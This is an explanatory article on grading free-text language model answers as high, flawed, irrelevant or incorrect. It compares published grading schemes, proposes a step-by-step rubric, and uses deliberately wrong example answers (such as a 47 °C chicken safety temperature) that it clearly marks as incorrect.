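# Grading free-text answers from language models as high, flawed, irrelevant or incorrect

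## What the four grades mean and why free-text answers need them

A free-text answer is one that a language model writes in its own words instead of picking from a list of options, so somebody has to read it to judge how good it is. One way to record that judgment is to give each answer one of four grades: high, flawed, irrelevant or incorrect. A high answer is right and useful. A flawed answer is mostly right but has a fault that matters. An irrelevant answer is not wrong, but it does not answer the question. An incorrect answer is wrong on the main point. This is one possible scheme, and other evaluators draw the lines between grades differently or use more of them.

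The grader is whoever assigns the grade, normally a person. If a second language model does this, evaluators call it an LLM (large language model) judge. Graders often check answers against a reference answer, which the evaluators know to be right. They also use a rubric, a set of written definitions and rules, to choose a grade. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, defines a rubric as a set of discrete levels, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet.

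### Why a key cannot mark free text

The simplest way to mark an answer is to compare it with a key, letter by letter. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains when this works. Marking a response means deciding whether it belongs to the set of right answers. If that set has exactly one member, a string comparison is enough. Mathematical expressions can have endlessly many equivalent forms, but a program can often check the equivalence by rule. Neither method works for ordinary language, because the same point can be paraphrased in more ways than anyone can list. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a pupil explaining how to separate salt from water. In the reference answer, the water evaporates and leaves the salt; the pupil wrote that the water "dried up". A string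 comparison would reject the pupil's answer even though it is right.

Even numerical answers can be graded wrongly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies three rules for extracting the final number to the same model outputs and gets 720, 1,159 and 1,192 right answers. The lowest count comes from a permissive rule that also picked up intermediate arithmetic. More often, rule-based checkers fail by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, reports that they accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

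*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, had the same problem. Models that wrote "the entire limb" were marked wrong because the key was "entire_limb". On nine questions of this kind, models failed 107 times even when they were given the relevant rule. When a program ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles, 25 of those 107 answers matched the key. Most of the others were paraphrases, which Epstein thinks only a human can judge. Epstein then added lists of options to the nine questions, and every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. Some of that rise may be because recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

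That last worry applies to multiple choice in general. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without showing it the question. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They prefer free-text answers, with a recent language model comparing each one with the reference answer. On the benchmarks they tested, the model's grades agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, so Epstein's "only a human" is probably too strong, though the grader, human or model, still has to read the answer for its meaning.

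### What a tick or a cross leaves out

Reading for meaning solves the problem of wording, but grading answers only as right or wrong still loses information. In Epstein's results, Kimi K2.6 answered 61.8% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Flash 60.6%, so the two look about equal on a right-or-wrong count. But Kimi K2.6 declined to answer 14.7% of the questions and gave a wrong answer without warning on 23.5%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 2.2% and was wrong without warning on 37.2%. Epstein treats the rate of wrong answers without warning as the main safety measure, because a clinic can pass a declined question to a person, but nothing flags a confident mistake.

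The answers models give vary just as much. For example, the reference answer to *Why does the Moon always show Earth the same face?* is that the Moon turns on its axis once per orbit because tides locked its rotation. NASA's *Tidal Locking* explains that Earth's gravity pulled the young Moon out of shape, the constant flexing turned energy into heat as the Moon spun, and the spin slowed until one turn took as long as one orbit. Here are four possible answers, one for each grade.

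| Grade | Definition | Answer to the Moon question |
|---|---|---|
| High | Right and useful | The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit Earth, because tides locked its rotation. |
| Flawed | Right in the main, with a fault that matters | The same, plus: "This is also why the far side is always dark." |
| Irrelevant | Not wrong, but no answer to the question | The Moon has phases because we see more or less of its sunlit half as it moves around Earth. |
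| Incorrect | Wrong on the main point | The Moon does not rotate, so the same side always faces us. |

The flawed answer explains the matter correctly but then adds a common mistake. NASA's *Traveling to the Dark Side* notes that both sides of the Moon receive sunlight, and the far side has day and night like the near side. The same page also shows why the incorrect answer is wrong. If the Moon did not rotate, people on Earth would see its other side.

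The grades depend on the main claim, the statement in an answer that settles the question asked. Here that is the statement about how the Moon turns. The high and flawed answers both get it right, the incorrect answer gets it wrong, and the irrelevant answer doesn't make one. A grader who can only mark answers right or wrong has no suitable mark for the flawed answer. Marking it right accepts the false claim that the far side is dark, while marking it wrong treats it the same as an answer that denies the Moon rotates at all. The irrelevant answer, which describes the Moon's phases, is also hard to mark because a line-by-line fact-check would find no errors in it.

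### The closest relative: labels for student answers

The closest published scheme to the four grades comes from research on automatic tutoring. SemEval is a series of workshops at which research teams run competing systems on the same data. For Task 7 of the 2013 round, Dzikovska and colleagues asked teams to label student answers of one or two sentences, given the question and a reference answer. The data came from the Student Response Analysis corpus, which has five labels. The table gives each label's definition, its share of each of the two test sets, and how a simpler, three-way version of the task treated it.

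| Label | Definition | Beetle | SciEntsBank | Three-way version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer | 41% | 42% | Correct |
| Partially correct incomplete | Some but not all of the information in the reference answer | 23% | 22% | Incorrect |
| Contradictory | Explicitly contradicts the reference answer | 28% | 9% | Contradictory |
| Irrelevant | On the subject, but without the necessary information | 3% | 27% | Incorrect |
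| Non-domain | No subject content, such as "I don't know" | 5% | 0.4% | Incorrect |

The corpus has two parts, Beetle and SciEntsBank. Beetle has about 3,000 answers that undergraduates typed to a computer tutor, covering 56 questions on basic electricity and electronics. SciEntsBank has about 10,000 answers from schoolchildren in grades 3 to 6, covering 197 questions from 15 areas of science.

Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew, who assembled the corpus, used five labels so that a tutoring program could respond differently to each kind of error (*Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, 2012). A student with a partial answer should hear that it is right so far but has gaps to fill. A student who contradicts the reference answer needs to change the answer, so encouragement to add more would be bad advice. A student who gives an irrelevant answer needs a hint about the relevant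 concepts, and "I don't know" may be a sign of frustration or confusion. Students learned measurably less when the Beetle tutor confused partial answers with contradictory ones. The same reasoning largely applies to language models. An editor can cut one sentence from a flawed answer, but an irrelevant answer means the user has to rephrase the question, and an incorrect one has to be discarded.

For the three-way version, Dzikovska and colleagues kept "correct" and "contradictory" and merged the other three labels into "incorrect". They did this for researchers who work on textual entailment, which means deciding whether someone who reads one text would infer that another statement is most likely true. A correct answer, taken together with its question, should entail the reference answer. The two-way version merged everything except "correct", which makes the two test sets look almost the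 same, with 41% correct answers in one and 42% in the other. The five labels show that the undergraduates mostly contradicted the reference answer or left something out, while the schoolchildren very often wrote about the subject without answering.

Some of that contrast probably comes from the labelling. According to the 2012 paper by Dzikovska and colleagues, human annotators labelled the Beetle answers with a finer scheme, and the researchers then moved every answer that was completely incorrect, or partly correct with some error, into "contradictory". For SciEntsBank, they started from annotations of each small component of the reference answer and applied rules. An answer that contradicted any component became "contradictory", one that covered all the expected components became "correct", and one that covered none and contradicted none became "irrelevant". A plainly mistaken answer that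 addressed none of the reference answer's components could therefore count as contradictory in Beetle and irrelevant in SciEntsBank. The organisers of the 2013 task checked the SciEntsBank test labels by hand, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The flawed answer about the Moon falls into this gap. It is contradictory under the Beetle scheme because it has correct parts and an error. But the SciEntsBank rules make it correct, because it covers everything in the reference answer and contradicts none of it, since the reference answer doesn't mention light and darkness. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew knew that an answer could be partly right and partly wrong, but they found few such answers in their data and decided against a separate label. That was reasonable for student answers of one or two sentences. Language models often write several paragraphs, which leave far more room for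 both a sound explanation and a false remark, so a scheme for grading them needs the flawed grade.

The corpus is also tidier than most sets of questions that people put to language models. Its makers removed questions with very open-ended answers, and the task's organisers removed those with several unrelated right answers. Even so, the labels were hard to assign by machine. A simple classifier in the 2012 paper counted the words an answer shared with the question and the reference answer. It recognised 2 of the 86 irrelevant answers in the Beetle training data and labelled 20 of them as correct, as one would expect if irrelevant answers use much the same words as correct ones. Nine teams entered the contest a year later, and on the two-way task only four of their systems beat a word-overlap baseline on average.

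Researchers still use both halves. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models assign the five labels. On the answers that were hardest for the models, they tended to err by choosing "partially correct incomplete", whether the true label was correct, contradictory or irrelevant. Flawed has the same middle position among the four grades, so graders are likely to give it to doubtful answers too.

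### Truth, help and the order of the grades

A single grade reflects both whether the answer is true and whether it helps the person who asked. The high answer about the Moon is true and helpful, and the incorrect one is neither. The account of the phases is true but does not help.

A grader can score such questions separately. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) describes a method that gives each of 996 SciEntsBank answers five scores, including one for avoiding conflict with the reference answer and one for staying within the scientific domain of the question. The phases answer would do well on both and lose its marks on a third, coverage of the necessary concepts. Separate scores give more information about an answer than a single grade does, but they require several judgements instead of one.

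Because the four grades combine the two questions, they are only partly an ordinal scale, that is, a set of categories with an order but no fixed distances between them. High clearly belongs at the top, and flawed belongs above incorrect, but the place of irrelevant is debatable. It could rank above incorrect because an answer about the phases of the Moon tells the reader nothing false, unlike the answer that the Moon does not rotate. If only truth counted, irrelevant would even rank above flawed. However, the incorrect answer is at least about rotation, which is the thing to explain, and a teacher can correct it in one sentence. An irrelevant answer is also harder to recognize as a non-answer than "I don't know", so a reader who knows little about the Moon may mistake the phases for the explanation.

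Published work does not settle whether irrelevant answers should rank above incorrect ones. The three-way version of the SemEval task grouped irrelevant answers with partially correct ones and kept contradictory answers separate. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) starts from the same five labels but groups irrelevant answers with contradictory ones and keeps partially correct answers separate. The CRAG question-answering benchmark ranks missing answers above incorrect ones, but a missing answer is easier to spot than an irrelevant one. The right order seems to depend on who reads the answers. If users will act on an answer without checking it, a false main claim does more damage than a true digression. A teacher or an editor who checks every answer may find an incorrect answer more useful than an irrelevant one.

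## Writing definitions that give every answer one grade

Every answer must fit exactly one grade. If an answer fits none, each grader has to make up a rule for it. If it fits two, two careful graders can disagree without either making a mistake. In both cases, some of the apparent difference between two models will come from differences between graders.

Short definitions like "right and useful" or "not wrong, but no answer to the question" fail both tests. Suppose a model is asked why the Moon always shows Earth the same face, and it replies "The Moon has phases because Earth's shadow falls on it." That is false, because the phases come from our changing view of the Moon's sunlit half. So the answer can't be irrelevant, if irrelevant answers are "not wrong". It also isn't wrong on the main point, which it never addresses, so no grade fits. Another model might reply "Because of the way the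 Moon moves", which is true but empty. Under these definitions, one grader could call this flawed because it is vague, and another could call it irrelevant because it tells the user nothing.

### The same questions in two orders

The fix is to replace the adjectives with questions. The grader asks them in a fixed order and stops as soon as one of them decides the grade. With relevance first, the procedure is:

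1. Does the answer address the question? If not, it is irrelevant.
2. Is the main claim right? If not, the answer is incorrect.
3. Does a fault remain that matters? If so, the answer is flawed. If not, it is high.

Every path through these questions ends in a grade, and an answer can take only one path, so the procedure passes both tests. Graders can still disagree, but now they can identify which question they disagree about.

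The word "address" needs a definition because a false answer can still address a question. A workable check is to suppose that everything in the answer is true and ask whether it would then tell the user at least part of what they asked. "The Moon does not rotate" passes this check but fails the second question. "Because of the way the Moon moves" doesn't pass, so it is irrelevant. In *TruthfulQA*, a test built around common misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) similarly call an answer informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) give "7 years of bad luck" as an example of an informative answer to what happens if you smash a mirror, even though it is a superstition.

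The truth-first order swaps the first two questions. The grader starts by asking whether the answer is right, grades it incorrect if it isn't, and only then asks whether it addresses the question. The truth question has to change slightly, to cover the answer's central statement, whatever its subject, because the grader doesn't yet know whether the answer contains a main claim.

The two orders nearly always lead to the same grade. If an answer addresses the question, its central statement is the main claim, so the grader checks the same thing in either order. A true digression, such as a correct account of the phases, is graded irrelevant either way. The grades differ only for false digressions, like the one about Earth's shadow. The grader stops at the first question in both cases, giving irrelevant if relevance comes first and incorrect if truth comes first. If the rubric doesn't specify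 the order, two graders could both follow it and disagree about this answer every time, so whoever writes the rubric has to specify it.

How often this matters depends on the questions. Lin and colleagues judged truth and informativeness separately, so their results give a rough idea. Their human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions and false but informative answers to 6%. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% and false but informative answers to 42%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so almost no answers were both false and uninformative. But their questions targeted misconceptions, which invite direct false answers, so other questions may produce more false digressions. We can't count these from the SciEntsBank labels, which don't record whether an irrelevant answer was also false.

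Checking relevance first is probably the better default because it is easier for the grader. The grader can usually judge relevance from the question alone, but can't use a reference answer about the Moon's rotation to check a claim about its phases. With this order, "not wrong" in the definition of irrelevant has to mean "not wrong about what the user asked".

Checking truth first makes more sense when the aim is to count false statements. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI tools for legal research, in effect does this. Its graders marked a response incorrect if it contained any factual inaccuracy, and considered the other categories only if it didn't. That seems right for lawyers, who can get into trouble for repeating a false statement of law whether or not it answered their question.

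### Where published schemes put off-topic answers

Other evaluators have handled irrelevant answers in different ways, depending on what they wanted to measure. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) grades systems that look up information before answering, and counts "wrong or irrelevant information" as incorrect. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) does much the same in IMO-GradingBench, a collection of graded proofs. In school testing, ETS's *Hand Scoring Condition Codes* has a special code for off-topic essays.

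| Scheme | What it grades | Where an off-topic answer goes |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG (Yang and colleagues) | Answers to factual questions | Incorrect, together with wrong answers |
| IMO-GradingBench (Luong and colleagues) | Mathematical proofs | Incorrect, together with wrong proofs |
| SemEval-2013, five labels | Short student answers | A label of its own, irrelevant |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Answers from legal research tools | Refusal, together with replies that decline to answer |
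| Condition codes (ETS) | School essays | A code outside the score scale, equivalent to zero |

Merging off-topic answers with wrong ones does little harm in a proof contest, where neither earns any credit. It does more harm when someone is trying to improve a model, because a model that answers the wrong question needs different work from one that gets facts wrong. The ETS approach is a good compromise because an off-topic essay scores zero but gets a code that records the reason.

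These differences also make it unsafe to compare "incorrect" rates across schemes. A model that often gives off-topic answers would have a higher incorrect rate under CRAG's definitions than under the four grades for the same answers.

### Grading truth and usefulness separately

An evaluator can avoid choosing an order in advance by having graders record truth and relevance (as a proxy for usefulness) separately, then working out the four grades afterwards. Three levels of truth and two of relevance give six possible combinations.

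| | Answers the question | Does not answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Central statement right, no fault that matters | High | Irrelevant |
| Central statement right, with a fault that matters | Flawed | Irrelevant |
| Central statement wrong | Incorrect | Irrelevant if relevance comes first, incorrect if truth comes first |

Each cell in the left column has its own grade, but cells in the right column share grades with others. If relevance comes first, all three cells in the right column become irrelevant, and the grade no longer shows whether the model's digressions were true. If truth comes first, the top two become irrelevant and the bottom one becomes incorrect, so the incorrect grade no longer shows whether the model tried to answer the question. An evaluator who records which of the six cells each answer belongs in can work out the grades both ways and see whether the order changes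 the result.

*Hallucination-Free?* used this kind of two-stage grading, though its second question was about sources. Graders first marked each response correct, incorrect or a refusal. For correct responses only, they then recorded whether the key statements cited sources that supported them, cited sources that didn't, or cited nothing. From these marks, the researchers labeled a response accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, hallucinated if it was incorrect or its sources didn't support it, and incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited nothing. Someone who disagrees with the rule for uncited answers can change it without grading the responses again.

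Even when raters score correctness and usefulness separately, their judgment of one can affect the other. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions for correctness, relevance and whether they mentioned risks. Two language models had written 200 of the answers and doctors had written the other 100. When the physicians rated whole answers, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the models. When they rated one sentence at a time, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, slightly above both models. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters had been treating length and detail as signs of correctness, since the doctors wrote shorter answers. If so, the physicians let an answer's usefulness affect their correctness ratings even though they could record it separately.

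When physicians in the same study rated single sentences instead of whole answers, their agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for correctness but fell from 0.71 to 0.32 for relevance, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rating would produce. One would expect this, since a rater can often check a fact in isolation, but a sentence of background may be relevant only because of what follows it. This is another reason to ask about relevance first, while the grader has the whole answer in mind, and to check each sentence for correctness afterwards.

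The careful reading took the physicians longer, averaging 460 seconds to rate six sentences of an answer, compared with 239 to rate the whole answer. Rating three sentences gave results close to those from six and took about as long as rating the whole answer. These figures compare two ways of reading, though, and don't measure the time a second question would add. Graders who follow the step-by-step procedure already answer both questions for every answer that addresses the user's question, so writing both results down takes almost no extra time. The extra work is in fact-checking off-topic answers, which graders could skip if they judged relevance first.

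That extra work usually isn't worth it. The full grid makes sense when false digressions could do serious harm, or when the people using the results disagree about the order. Otherwise, a grader can give the single grade and add a mark when an off-topic answer is plainly false. This keeps most of the detail that a single grade alone would lose, without the grader having to check every digression for errors.

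### How many categories to use

An evaluator using the grid needs a reason to stop at four grades. Merging categories until graders agree often enough is circular, because merging can raise agreement without improving the grading. Suppose two graders give the same grade to 80 of 100 answers, and in 10 of the other 20 cases one chose high and the other flawed. Merging high and flawed would raise agreement to 90 answers.

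*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a scheme for labelling the steps that AI agents take when they use tools, has a short proof that such a merger can never lower raw agreement. If two graders use label *k* on the same material *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ times, their overlap on that label is the smaller of the two numbers. Merging labels adds up the counts before taking the smaller one, and

min(Σ*x*ₖ, Σ*y*ₖ) ≥ Σ min(*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ).

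In the scheme's own data, agreement was 0.982 with 24 labels and 0.986 after merging them into eight. Agreement was also 0.986 with a single label for everything, so the eight labels did no better than a scheme that carries no information about the type of step. For a fair comparison, people would need to label the material again under each scheme. Measures that correct for chance agreement can rise or fall when labels are merged, because random graders also agree more often when there are fewer categories.

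Bologna and colleagues collapsed their five-point ratings of whole answers to three points because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but no value. This is reasonable if nobody would act on the difference, but higher raw agreement afterwards wouldn't have justified it.

An evaluator shouldn't switch grading schemes halfway through a comparison, because the choice of scale can change the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models' average scores matched the people's most closely on the 0–5 scale, less closely on the 0–100 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale, so a narrower range doesn't always improve agreement. The raters could use fractions, so the experiment varied the range of numbers and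 not the number of categories.

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed recent scheme for free-text answers. It defines eight classes by how an answer relates to the reference answer. The examples below use the instruction *Name three cities in Europe* and the reference answer "Paris, Rome, Madrid".

| Class | Example | Closest of the four grades |
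|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid | High |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain | High |
| Alternative-correct | Berlin, Vienna, Oslo | High |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | High |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | Flawed |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | Flawed |
| Invalid | Cairo, Tokyo, Lima | Incorrect |
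| Contradictory | Europe has no cities | Incorrect |

The top three classes rank equally, and each row below them is worse than the one before. The scheme's main advantage over the four grades is that it separates an answer that leaves something out from one that adds something false. The Moon answer with the remark about the dark far side would be overinclusive-invalid.

Yotkova and colleagues use the order to test automatic scorers. If a scorer measures correctness, its average score should fall as the classes get worse. Eight classes make 28 pairs. Three of these are ties, which leaves 25 pairs in which the better class should have the higher average.

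To run this test, they built CAP-Correctness, a set of 8,827 answers to questions from school and university-level tests. A language model wrote each answer to fit a chosen class. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of the answers and mostly agreed with the intended classes. Only one person relabelled each answer, so the data can't be used to measure how well two people would agree on the eight classes.

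Their own scorer, CAP, turns the reference answer and the model's answer into full statements. It then uses a textual entailment model to estimate whether each statement follows from the other, conflicts with it or does neither ("neutral"). In each direction, the score is the probability that the statement follows plus 0.3 times the probability of neutral. The final score combines the two directions:

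CAP = 0.85 × (does the answer follow from the reference?) + 0.15 × (does the reference follow from the answer?)

CAP got 21 of the 25 comparisons right. COMET, a learned measure from machine translation and the best of the older scorers in the test, got 16. Given two individual answers from different levels, CAP put the better one first 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for COMET and 50% for guessing.

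The formula also explains CAP's worst mistakes. "Paris and Rome" follows from the reference answer, but the reference answer doesn't follow from it. If the entailment model labels the first direction entailment and the second neutral, both with full confidence, the score is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90. An answer that names all three cities and adds a true remark has the labels reversed, so it gets 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.41. The incomplete answer therefore scores higher than the complete one, and CAP ranked such pairs correctly only 16% of the time. "Berlin, Vienna, Oslo" is entirely right but gets 0.30, because neither list follows from the other. For now, CAP is more useful for research on scorers than as a replacement for a grader.

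The eight classes don't fully pass the two tests for a set of grades either. They have no class for off-topic answers, so a true account of the Moon's phases would have to go into "invalid", which is meant for wrong answers. An answer that names two of the three cities and adds Cairo is both partial and overinclusive-invalid. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can combine faults like this and that their scheme allows only one label. The four grades avoid this particular overlap because either fault makes an answer flawed.

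Four grades also keep most of the information that the eight classes give about real models. Yotkova and colleagues had annotators label answers from three models to 1,000 questions. The counts below are theirs, grouped by the last column of the table.

| Model | High | Flawed | Incorrect (including any off-topic answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 827 | 43 | 129 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 532 | 258 | 209 |
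| Qwen3-8B | 811 | 89 | 99 |

The biggest difference, Gemini's many incomplete answers, is still clear. Two of the eight classes were nearly empty, with each model giving at most 16 overinclusive-invalid answers and at most eight contradictory ones. The prompt asked for no more than three sentences without elaboration, which probably kept false additions rare. For long answers, an evaluator might well want to split flawed into "incomplete" and "contains a false statement". Any such split is worth making only if someone would act differently because of it and graders can make the distinction in new answers.

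### A model rubric

The rubric below uses the four grades and has graders check relevance first. Graders must quote the fault whenever they give flawed, which should discourage them from using it for answers they are unsure about. The language models that Cong and colleagues tested overused the middle label and often marked hard partial answers as fully correct, so the rubric also requires graders to look for faults before they give high.

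Someone who had no part in writing a rubric like this should test it before it is used. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a fourth evaluator, who had only the written criteria and hadn't seen the earlier labels, graded 48 responses and reached the same final label in 85.4% of cases. Disagreements in such a test show which lines need rewriting.

1. Read the question, the reference answer and the whole answer before choosing a grade.
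2. If the reply only declines to answer, give **irrelevant** and add the mark "abstention".
3. Suppose everything in the answer is true. If it still wouldn't tell the user any of what they asked, give **irrelevant**. Add the mark "false" if its central statement is plainly untrue.
4. Otherwise, underline the main claim, the statement that settles the question.
5. Compare the main claim with the reference answer by meaning, not wording. Accept a different answer if it is also right.
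6. If the main claim is wrong, or the answer makes two main claims that conflict, give **incorrect**.
7. If the main claim is right, go through the rest sentence by sentence. Look for false statements, and then for anything important that is missing.
8. If you find a fault that matters to someone relying on the answer, give **flawed** and quote or describe the fault.
9. If you find none, give **high**. Ignore length, style and harmless slips.
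10. If you are unsure, give the grade that these steps lead to and add the mark "doubtful". Do not use flawed as a compromise.

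## Telling a flawed answer from an incorrect one

The rubric separates flawed answers from incorrect ones by whether the main claim is right. An evaluator could instead count how many of an answer's statements are true, or judge whether someone who acted on the answer would come to harm or lose money. These three rules often give the same grade, but they can give very different grades to a long answer with one serious mistake.

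### Three rules, four answers

A wrong answer about the Moon hurts nobody, so a more practical question shows the differences better: *At what temperature is a roast chicken safe to eat?* US food safety advice is 74 °C (165 °F) in the thickest part of the meat. Suppose a model gives an answer with ten statements:

1. Raw chicken can carry salmonella.
2. It can also carry campylobacter.
3. Enough heat kills both.
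4. A roast chicken is safe to eat once the thickest part reaches 47 °C.
5. A food thermometer is the best way to check.
6. The probe should go into the thickest part of the thigh.
7. It should not touch the bone.
8. The colour of the meat is not a reliable guide.
9. Raw chicken should stay away from salad.
10. Leftovers should go into the fridge within two hours.

Statement 4 has two digits swapped, and the other nine are true. Under the share rule, which counts true statements, the answer is 90% right. But statement 4 is the only one that answers the question, and a cook who follows it will serve undercooked chicken. The answer is therefore incorrect under both the main-claim rule and the harm rule.

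The table compares it with three variations. In the table, the share rule makes an answer incorrect if fewer than 80% of its statements are true, and "flawed" means flawed at worst.

| Answer | Share rule | Main-claim rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at 47 °C, plus nine true statements | 90%: flawed | Wrong: incorrect | Food poisoning: incorrect |
| Not safe below 82 °C, plus nine true statements | 90%: flawed | Wrong: incorrect | Dry meat: flawed |
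| Safe at 74 °C, plus eight true statements and advice to rinse the raw chicken, which spreads bacteria | 90%: flawed | Right: flawed | Food poisoning: incorrect |
| Safe at 74 °C, plus six true statements and three wrong dates from the history of the thermometer | 70%: incorrect | Right: flawed | None: flawed |

The share rule does worst. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because the first three answers all score 90%. Padding an answer also raises its score. Ten more true statements about chicken would raise the 47 °C answer's score to 95%.

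In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little a fatal error changes this kind of score. They had a language model answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each. The model then rewrote each answer twice, once without the most important piece of information and once with that information falsified. They scored all three versions with FActScore, which splits an answer into statements and reports the share that a trusted source supports. On the 3,000 questions with a single right answer, the original versions averaged 82.6%. The average fell only to 76.6% when the key information was falsified, and was 82.8% when it was removed.

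Another test was closer to the main-claim rule. A model labelled the statements that were vital to the question, and the test flagged any answer with an unsupported vital statement. This caught 89.5% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45.0% of the originals. Some of those originals may have been wrong, since they were what the model first wrote. But the model labelled about four statements per answer as vital, so a sound answer had about four chances to be flagged. Checking only the statement that settles the question should cause fewer false alarms.

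### What it takes to grade by harm

The harm rule comes closest to what users care about, but graders need expert knowledge to apply it, as *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study adapted 100 cases from real requests in which doctors asked specialists for advice, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a good answer should recommend the action and 3 or less means it shouldn't. A mistake is more severe the further the action's rating is from the midpoint, so leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is severe. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

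By this measure, between 2.9% and 24.6% of a model's answers could have caused severe harm, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The ratings can show which errors are dangerous, but the physicians had to give 12,747 ratings for 100 cases.

It takes less work to write harm into the definitions of the grades. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* did this for 6,291 answers to rheumatology questions. A language model rated 79.1% of them correct, 14.9% partially correct (minor or outdated inaccuracies) and 6.0% incorrect (major errors with potential for harm). The model agreed only weakly with physicians when it separately rated how closely the answers followed the guidelines, so its correctness ratings may be rough too.

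The definitions also leave it unclear how to grade some answers whose main point is wrong. One chatbot wrote that no JAK inhibitor, a class of drug, was approved for a form of spinal arthritis. This was out of date because the chatbot relied on a guideline that didn't include the latest approvals. If a patient had asked whether such a drug was available, the main claim would be wrong, yet the answer could count as partially correct because the mistake is "outdated". The definitions also don't clearly cover a harmless mistake about the main point.

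An error's type is also easy to mistake for its severity. In July 2026, Epstein collected 571 wrong answers from ten models on AusClinBench and could classify 153 of them. Of these, 66% gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% gave a value that no rule contains. The first version of the benchmark called this classification "severity". Epstein has since dropped that name because the classification describes where a wrong answer came from, and nobody had rated the harm the answers would do.

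A rule taken from another country may do more harm than an invented one. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight of 28 models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance, which would probably do more damage than a made-up billing code. Evaluators who want to know about harm have to assess it directly. *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assessed correctness, completeness and potential harm separately in answers about eye disease.

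The best general solution is probably to grade an answer by its main claim and record harm as a separate mark. Most graders can judge whether the main claim matches a reference answer, and the harm mark flags dangerous advice even when the main claim is right.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

For a short answer, a grader can find the main claim and its faults just by reading. A long one needs a more systematic method:

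1. Split the answer into statements that someone could check separately. "Put the probe in the thigh, away from the bone" becomes two statements.
2. Check each statement against the reference answer or another trusted source, and mark it supported, contradicted or undetermined.
3. Mark the main claim.
4. Give the grade. If the evidence contradicts the main claim, the answer is incorrect. If the evidence supports it but a fault that matters remains elsewhere, the answer is flawed.

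In the chicken answer, the check finds that nine statements are supported and one, the main claim, is contradicted. A grader in a hurry could check the main claim first and stop if it is wrong. The full check is worth the time when the developers will use the list of errors to improve the model.

The share of true statements depends partly on how the grader splits the answer. If a grader treats the first three statements about bacteria as one, the chicken answer has eight statements and its share of true ones falls from 90% to 87.5%. Programs also split answers inconsistently. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that a claim-checking program, run twice on the same answers, produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, concludes that scores based on different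 ways of splitting are not directly comparable. These differences affect the main-claim rule less because its grade doesn't depend on the total number of statements.

Some claims have no source that settles them. When the program in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had no retrieved evidence for a true claim, it gave the claim the same label as a false one, so graders need the "undetermined" mark. Experts also leave some questions open. AusClinBench has five immunisation questions on which the guideline gives no directive, so the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Models gave a directive anyway in 115 of 140 answers. The reference answer should say when a question is open, so that graders can treat a confident recommendation as a wrong main claim.

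The evidence can also be wrong. Epstein took the answer to a question about rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020, so he at first marked 19 of 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. When several good models contradict a reference answer in the same way, the evaluator should recheck the reference answer.

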